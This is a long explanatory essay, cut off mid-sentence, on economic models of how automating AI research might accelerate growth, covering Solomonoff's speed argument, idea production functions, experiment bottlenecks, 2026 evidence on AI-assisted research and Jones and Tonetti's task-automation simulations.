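Growth models usually take the pace of technical progress as given. They describe how cheaper computers affect the economy, but not why computers get cheaper. But machines that can do any job can also design chips and write better algorithms, so the pace of progress would depend on the machines themselves. This feedback loop could turn fast growth into accelerating growth.

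### The speed argument

Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Then programs that think as well as the engineers take over, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, as before. The programs now run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

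By this reasoning, computing speed exceeds any finite limit within four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the argument this way in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed it in 2010.

Ray Solomonoff, who was working on machine learning in the 1950s, had already published a version with equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagines people buying machines that join the community of computer scientists:

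dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1; x is the amount of computing a dollar buys; and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. Solomonoff sets A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, x doubles every two years.

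AI researchers make computing cheaper, which makes it possible to run more of them, so in the equations c becomes infinite at a definite date. With R at 0.1, that date is 11 years away. It is 4.5 years away if spending is ten times as high and 21 years away if spending is a tenth as high.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold before that point. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

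### When each doubling is harder than the last

Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one needs m times as much as the one before. Researchers who run on the new chips also work twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of m/2. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is

2 / (1 − m/2) = 4 / (2 − m) years,

provided that m is below 2. If m is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is an ordinary exponential. If m is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

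For transistors, m has been far below 2. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings, so m is about 1.15 and the total is 4.7 years instead of 4. Their highest estimate, a 26-fold rise, gives 4.8 years. For m to reach 2, research effort would have had to rise about two-million-fold. Ideas getting harder to find is therefore not enough to refute the speed argument.

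A more serious problem is that the argument treats thinking as the only input to research. Chip companies also spend money on laboratories, equipment and test chips, and a faster AI program does not shorten the time a factory takes to process a silicon wafer. The last row of the table includes an assumed six months per doubling for making and testing the new chips, however fast the researchers think.

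| | Years for 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every two years | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Machine researchers, m = 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Machine researchers, m = 1.15 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, with six months of making and testing each time | 5.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

With the delay, computing eventually improves fourfold every year. This rate is constant, though much faster than any sustained in the past. Any fixed delay removes the singularity in this way, and its length sets the final growth rate.

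Physical limits might come first. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the energy efficiency of ordinary silicon chips can double about eight more times. If m is 1.15 and nothing delays them, machine researchers would achieve those eight doublings in under five years instead of 16. They would then need a different kind of computer to improve efficiency further.

### The idea production function

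Economists describe the same problem with an idea production function:

dQ/dt = R^λ × Q^φ.

Q is the level of technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R is now research effort. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add. It is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as many improvements, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ shows how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. (The formula from Aghion and colleagues has 1 + φ as its exponent, so the dividing value there is φ = 0. Here it is φ = 1.)

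Dividing by Q gives the growth rate, R^λ × Q^(φ−1). Suppose the number of researchers stays constant. If φ is above 1, each advance raises the growth rate and Q becomes infinite at a definite date. If φ is exactly 1, as Solomonoff assumed, the growth rate is constant. If φ is below 1, technology keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that measured values of φ are well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which sustained their growth by adding researchers.

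Automation changes the condition. If machines do all the research and better computing runs proportionally more of them, R rises in step with Q, and the equation becomes

dQ/dt = constant × Q^(λ+φ).

Growth now keeps accelerating if λ + φ is above 1, even if φ alone is below 1. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

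The condition is the same as

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1,

where r is the return to research. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ and φ separately. An r above 1 corresponds to an m below 2.

The table compares transistors with AI algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of its growth and assume that research effort in AI has roughly tripled each year.

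| | Yearly growth in technology | Yearly growth in research effort | r | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 1.4-fold | 1.07-fold | 5 | 1.15 |
| AI algorithms, low estimate for the largest models | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| AI algorithms, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| AI algorithms, high estimate | 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.4 |

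AI algorithms have improved much faster than chips, but companies have increased their research effort so quickly that the return on that effort is lower than for chips. The three estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The highest includes improvements at every stage of building a model, whereas the other two include only improvements in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text.

A feedback loop can also exist for decades without producing runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of chip design, in which engineers use software that runs on earlier chips. If the elasticity of substitution σ between people and computers in research is 1, runaway growth requires computers' share of the research input to exceed 1/r, which is about a fifth for transistors. Moore's law did not accelerate, so computers' share was probably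 smaller, or other inputs held the research back.

### Loops that run through the whole economy

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to world output. Its growth sped up for as long as more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A curve fitted to data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047.

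That curve is weak evidence for any particular date, because estimates of ancient output are rough and the loop broke around 1880, when birth rates fell. Davidson thinks AI could restore the loop, and he found growth above 30% a year plausible by 2100 but "far from certain". The same kind of model predicts stagnation without AI. If the population stops growing, the number of researchers eventually stops growing too, and with φ below 1, technology then grows more and more slowly.

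Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together. Suppose 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Improvements in one field alone would not make growth accelerate, but when software and chips both improve by 1%, research in each field speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough.

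Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years with software research fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors automated. But this result depends on the assumed strength of each link, and there is little evidence on several of them.

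Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the growth that comes from machines building more machines, but might not transform the economy by itself.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses its judgement to put rough odds on three feedback loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It gives the software loop a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The odds are 65% for the chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and 80% for the chip production loop, in which AI helps make more of them.

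The loops also run at different speeds. A company can start using a better algorithm within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the effect of delays with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. Similarly, a loop through chip factories could be strong enough to accelerate and still take decades to change the economy.

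### Experiments as a bottleneck

Software research doesn't have to wait for factories, but it still needs experiments. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes time on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its released models.

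If AI supplies unlimited thinking while the number of experiments stays the same, the increase in effective research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose each accounts for half of research spending. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited thinking at most doubles effective research. The limit is 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9, and there is no limit at 1 or above.

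So even a good estimate of σ could leave the size of the speed-up very uncertain, and nobody has a good estimate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run fewer useful tests each year.

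Human work could be a bottleneck too. The economist Benjamin Jones (a different person from Charles Jones) argued in 2025 that extra computing for AI researchers is worth less and less if people still have to do part of the research. The ability of the AI researchers also matters, and cheaper chips let more copies run without making each one more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

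AI might also improve only some parts of the technology. Suppose a model uses half its computing for one process and half for another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if the first process eventually needed no computing, the model would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This answers Benjamin Jones's concern about human work better than the concern about experiments, since a clever program still needs chips to test its ideas. However, the economic loop could pay for more chips, and AI companies already use growing revenue and investment to buy them.

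Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, they can run twice as many. This helps less if the method works only on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, so researchers may need more computing before they can make some discoveries.

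Finally, better researchers may need fewer experiments. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks AI could rapidly produce many such discoveries as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is encouraging about the quality of AI's ideas, but mathematics is close to the ideal case for the speed argument because a proof requires little besides thinking. Pachocki acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments.

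In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that he expected a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist to be worth much more than n scientists, because its parts could share ideas directly, while people have to put them into words. This would make λ greater than 1 in the idea production function, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated effort makes it less than 1.

### How much AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

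Much of the evidence on individual researchers' productivity is self-reported. Anthropic staff said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR notes that both surveys were reported with strong cautions about these figures. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. The gain is much less than eightfold because writing code is only part of their work.

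Cunningham and colleagues use the Anthropic survey to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that increase in the score raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per ECI point.

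The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI added nothing to researchers' productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

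A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, each gain in ability leads to a second gain about 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.56 times the second, and so on. Including the original, these gains add up to 2.3 times the original gain. In this model, progress would speed up to 2.3 times its old pace and then stop accelerating. If researchers are only twice as productive, progress would settle at about 1.4 times its old pace.

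METR's investigation of Anthropic found a speed-up of about this size. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. A doubling of the pace is consistent with that forecast, but also with a feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth. METR's analysis of bottlenecks would be the best evidence for choosing between them, but Anthropic redacted it from the published version.

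Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

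The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). His claim is hard to reconcile with the index unless the effect appeared very recently or was too small to show there. The index is better evidence than his claim because it measures what the models can do.

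Data from inside companies also show slower gains than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests predict. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's test on speeding up the training of a small language model, the two best agents found improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%. Human volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, so there was less left to find.

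In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

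The factor of seven is large partly because progress was slow in the earlier period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but mainly through reasoning and other post-training, which this measure leaves out. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

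Even if AI progress has accelerated, AI doing research may not be the cause. OpenAI attributes most of the faster fall in loss to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed.

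These figures measure how productive researchers feel, how much code they merge, how well models score on tests and how accurately they predict text, but not economic output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. Companies can check automatically whether a program runs faster, so they can train AI on that kind of task far more easily than on managing a hospital or negotiating a contract.

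Even runaway progress in computing would raise output only modestly while computers account for a few percent of income. A larger rise would require computers to take over more of the work people do now.

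## How the slowest tasks hold back growth

The more work machines take over, the more output depends on the work that people still do. The economist Michael Kremer published a version of this idea in 1993 as the O-ring theory. According to Conversable Economist, it was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold. Charles Jones and two co-authors later built a model of the whole economy on the same principle. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used a newer version to estimate how quickly AI could raise growth.

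### Many tasks, all of them necessary

Aghion and colleagues treat output as the result of many different tasks:

Y = A × (average of Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Xᵢ is how much of task i gets done, A is general technology, and the average runs over all tasks. People do each task until engineers automate it, and then machines do it. The tasks are complements (σ is below 1), so the exponent inside the average is negative. If one task hardly gets done, the average becomes very large and output very small, no matter how much of the other tasks gets done.

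Suppose a firm has 100 workers and ten tasks, which it needs in equal amounts (σ = 0), so ten people work on each. If machines take over one task at almost no cost, the firm can put about 11 people on each of the other nine, and output rises by 11%. When five tasks are left, output has doubled. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from two tasks to one raises output from five times its original level to ten times, and once machines do the last task too, the number of workers no longer limits output.

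When machines are plentiful, output in this model is proportional to

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)),

where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.3, output grows by 1.4%/0.7 = 2% a year, and it can go on doing so indefinitely. This is one way to explain how automation could continue for 150 years without speeding up growth. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the fraction of tasks done by machines approaches 100%, but workers still earn about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

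With σ below 1, growth explodes in this model only if machines do every task. If σ were 1, growth would explode once machines did a large enough fraction of tasks.

### Perfect machines for part of the work

Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks while nothing else changes. Let s be the share of all spending that goes to those tasks. Each group of tasks contributes to Y^((σ−1)/σ) in proportion to its share of spending, so these tasks contribute a fraction s and the others 1 − s. As the amount of the perfected tasks goes to infinity, the negative exponent reduces their contribution to zero, which leaves

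Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ).

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain in output:

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely good software raises output by 1/0.98, or about 2%. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that labour earns two-thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for tasks a remote worker could do, so s is one-third. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 1.5^0.43, or about 19%. (The paper prints 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19.)

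| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38-fold |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Conversable Economist also reports a figure of 19%, from Jones's journal article, but it comes from a different calculation in which cognitive labour makes up 50% of inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

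For software, the choice of σ makes little practical difference unless σ is close to 1, but for cognitive work it makes an enormous difference. Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 in their March 2026 version, citing a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because firms can switch tasks from people to machines, which makes the measured elasticity higher than the elasticity between tasks. The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1, but on its own it would also fit a value much closer to 1.

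The formula holds the amount of every other task constant, which assumes that the accountants, programmers and others whom the machines replace stop working. If they instead took physical jobs and became as productive as the people already doing them, twice as many people would do physical work. With the same σ of 0.3, output would then rise by 48% rather than 19%. Retraining that many people would take years, and some would never become as productive, so the true figure is probably between the two. It is still a one-time rise in the level of output, and a modest one for perfect machines that cover a third of the economy.

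### Where growth came from after 1950

Real machines improve gradually, and businesses keep finding new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti allow for both. In their model the amount of task i is

Xᵢ = ψ_k,i Kᵢ + ψ_l,i Lᵢ,

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour assigned to the task, and ψ_k,i and ψ_l,i are how productive each is at it. A firm uses whichever is cheaper.

When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost the same, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machine's work gets cheaper. If a warehouse replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour with a robot that costs the same, it saves nothing that year. But if the cost of the robot's work falls by 5% a year, the warehouse pays about $18 for the same work after ten years, whereas a person would have become hardly any faster.

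Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore

baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity across all tasks. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other industries they studied, the gap was at least 3.2 points.

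The low figure for people excludes the effects of better education, which the official TFP figures already remove. Jones and Tonetti point out that, without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of reaching 42%. Further improvement in those machines would have added almost nothing, and TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

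In the software example, perfect software adds only 2% to output, but this assumes that it does only the tasks software does today. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from giving machines new tasks, and people expect AI to take on new tasks too.

### Asking ChatGPT about the past

The accounting depends on how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in each decade. For private business as a whole, the estimates rise from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. By 2023, people did only 19% of tasks but still earned 58% of income.

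In a disclaimer in the January version, Jones and Tonetti call these estimates the key "weak link" in the results. The published instructions are another reason for doubt, because those for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

The results are very sensitive to the estimated speed of automation. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth could account for nearly all of TFP growth. The results also depend on the elasticity, σ. Freezing automation removes at least 57% of growth if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

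The general finding that machines improve faster than people is easy to believe without ChatGPT's estimates, but the 87% figure depends on how accurately ChatGPT estimated how much work machines did in 1957.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop through research. Part of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a lot but people by only 0.5% a year. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so output rises and pays for more research.

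In one simulation, AI continues past patterns of automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March version of this simulation, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other simulation, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, or 9.5 points a year faster than people. Those slides have the newest full set of figures.

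| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: income per person above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: income per person above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Moore's Law Everywhere: growth in 2030 | Not simulated | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Moore's Law Everywhere: growth in 2040 | Not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Moore's Law Everywhere: income per person in 2040, relative to trend | Not simulated | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

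In each simulation, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. In the March version of the Moore's Law case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, and the faster growth in the May slides would bring that date forward. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If the fraction of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is.

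In the past-patterns case, these endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February seminar by Jones and Tonetti, says income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything.

For the ending in which people's tasks shrink towards zero, Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ. It is the growth in income per person that eventually follows from each 1% of growth in total output. With population growth n, long-run growth in income per person is

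g = Φn / (1 − Φ).

If Φ is 1 or more and the population is growing, no constant growth rate satisfies the equation and growth explodes. Φ is 2.06 in the Moore's Law case. It is 0.95 in the past-patterns case, so if the population grows by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year, though only after a very long transition.

That 19% is very sensitive to the past rate of automation. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, raising that rate from 1.7% to 1.8% of remaining tasks a year pushes Φ above 1, and lowering it to 1.5% cuts long-run growth to about 7%. ChatGPT's estimates cannot be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. The slow start is a more robust result, because growth accelerates slowly when Φ is near 1, whether above or below it.

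Both simulations begin in 2020, and in the May slides the Moore's Law case already has growth of 4.7% in its first year, whereas actual US growth was 2.1% in 2025. If the break with past growth began in 2026 instead, growth would reach 13% in about 2046.

### How much of Moore's law is in "Moore's Law Everywhere"

In this simulation, people's productivity grows by 0.5% a year and machines' productivity grows 9.5 percentage points faster, at about 10% a year. At that rate, machines become about seven times as productive over 20 years. The price-performance of AI chips has recently grown by 49% a year, which would multiply it by about 2,900 over the same period.

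The figure is low because it describes how fast machines improved at making computers, and the computers themselves improved much faster. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. Jones and Tonetti attribute about 3.9 points of this to machines improving faster than workers, and up to 9.0 points to baseline growth, which includes better products. The simulation includes only the first part, so it leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by Moore's law.

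The model's other settings show how much this matters. Growth at the start of a simulation is roughly

0.6% + 0.37 × gap,

where 0.37 is capital's share of income and 0.6% combines baseline growth with the growth of capital per person. This gives about 2% for a gap of 3.6 points and 4.1% for a gap of 9.5, close to the March simulations. If all machines improved as fast as AI chips, growth would start at about 15% a year.

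In this model, machines include trucks, machine tools and buildings as well as computers. Koh and Magee found that energy technologies improved by 3–13% a year, so 10% is already optimistic for the average machine. The simulation reasonably represents a world in which machinery in general improves unusually fast, but it doesn't test what happens if all work gets cheaper at the pace of computing, as the third premise claims.

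### When no weak link is human

The investor Peter McCluskey, who heard Jones present these results, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argued on the blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026 that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and helping patients with dementia through the night for at least several decades. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and thinks that by about then machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

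The model's full-automation case provides a test. Once machines do everything, output is

Y = BK,

where K is the stock of machines and

B = (average of ψ_k,i^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

leaving aside general technology. Labour has dropped out, and people can build more machines with the output of the old ones. McCluskey is right about this, and it is a big change. A society cannot quickly produce more electricians, but it can build more robots that do electrical work, even if they are bad at it.

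Slow tasks would still hold back output after machines took them over, because B also depends on the elasticity σ. With σ below 1, B depends most on the tasks machines do worst. Suppose a unit of capital produces 100 units of work at 95% of tasks but only one unit at the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, B is about 32. If machines then became infinitely productive at the 95%, B would rise only to about 72.

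This does not prevent explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, because they assume that research improves machines equally fast at every task. In that case σ affects the level of B but not its growth rate. If instead robots that install wiring improved by 5% a year while chips improved by 49%, growth in B would eventually fall towards 5%. Output could still grow faster than 5% a year, since people would keep adding machines.

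McCluskey also says that entering his assumptions into Jones's model should produce his forecast. A rough calculation supports him. The growth rate of an economy that runs on machines alone is again h + sB, less depreciation, where h is the rate at which machines improve and s is now the share of output invested. Jones and Tonetti set s at 20%, depreciation at 5% a year and output at 0.4 of the value of capital. If machines did everything from 2030 and improved by 10% a year, growth would start at 13% and reach 27% by 2040, which compounds to about 31% over a full year. At the slower rate of improvement in the past-patterns case, growth in 2040 would be about 11%.

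The calculation generously assumes that by 2030 factories will have built enough robots to do everyone's work. Its result also depends heavily on that date. For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining tasks every year, 20 times the rate that ChatGPT estimated for the past.

McCluskey replies that the past is a poor guide because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have shown up in them. His main evidence is METR's chart showing that AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, a pattern he expects to extend to physical work. His point about the data is fair, but extending the pattern to physical work is a much bigger step, since METR's tasks are done on a computer. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, because people still do most of the driving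 more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

The rate of automation affects growth much more than McCluskey claims. He attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity, but the two March simulations use the same elasticity, and growth in 2040 is more than four times as high in the one with faster-improving machines. Automation in that simulation starts at about 4% of remaining tasks a year, instead of 1.7%. This correction helps McCluskey's case, because it makes the future rate of automation worth arguing about.

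### Speeding up the slow tasks

People may also keep doing the slow tasks and get much better at them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists several ways Jones and Tonetti's model might be too pessimistic.

Companies could aim their research at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines for every task at once, but in practice, as a task takes a growing share of spending, automating it becomes more profitable. This incentive also existed after 1950, so the historical rate of automation already includes its effects. For it to produce faster growth, AI would have to strengthen companies' response to it, for example by making it cheaper to design a robot for one awkward job.

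Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than other research advances. This is a real limitation, but the returns to research in the model are not especially low. With the March settings, 1% more research effort eventually makes machines 1.4% more productive in the past-patterns case and 3.3% in the Moore's Law case. Estimates of the same return for AI algorithms range from 0.8% to 2.1%. Growth is slow in the model mainly because better machines add little to output while people still do essential tasks.

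A stronger objection is that people and machines often do a task together. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. But AI might also help radiologists write reports and plan treatment, speeding up tasks that people still do. This cannot happen in Jones and Tonetti's model, where a computer either does a task or has no effect on how well a person does it.

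Jones and Tonetti could reply that when a computer does part of a person's task, that part is a smaller task that has been automated. The disagreement would then be partly about how finely to divide up work, but it still affects the forecast. In the scenario where some tasks always need a person, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year by introspection. If AI tools raised that rate to 3%, income per person would grow faster in the long run than it does today, even though those tasks would still need people.

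Firms can also reorganise production so that they need less of the slow task. A string quartet still takes four musicians, but a recording of one performance can reach millions of listeners. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting people invent new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, a better procedure is equivalent to higher productivity at the task.

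Sometimes a firm can drop a task altogether. The formula for infinitely good machines also applies here, because a task that production no longer requires can't limit output. With σ at 0.3, eliminating a task that takes 10% of spending raises output by about 5%, or by 16% if all the labor and capital used for it move to other work. The gain is larger for tasks that take a larger share of spending, which tend to be the slow ones.

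Reorganisation has usually been slow, however. Factory owners gained most from electric motors after they rebuilt their factories around them. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, notes that this transition was not complete until the 1940s, about six decades after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Software firms can reorganise much faster than factories because they have no buildings to replace. A hospital has to change its wards, its staffing rules and what its patients' families will accept before it can manage with fewer night nurses.

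## Energy, materials and machines

Once machines do every task, the number of workers no longer limits output. People can build more machines, but each one takes metal, electricity and time to make. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

### Hardware and software

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide them into hardware, which performs physical action, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware in this sense includes human muscles, ordinary machines and computers. Software includes human thinking as well as computer programs. Output is

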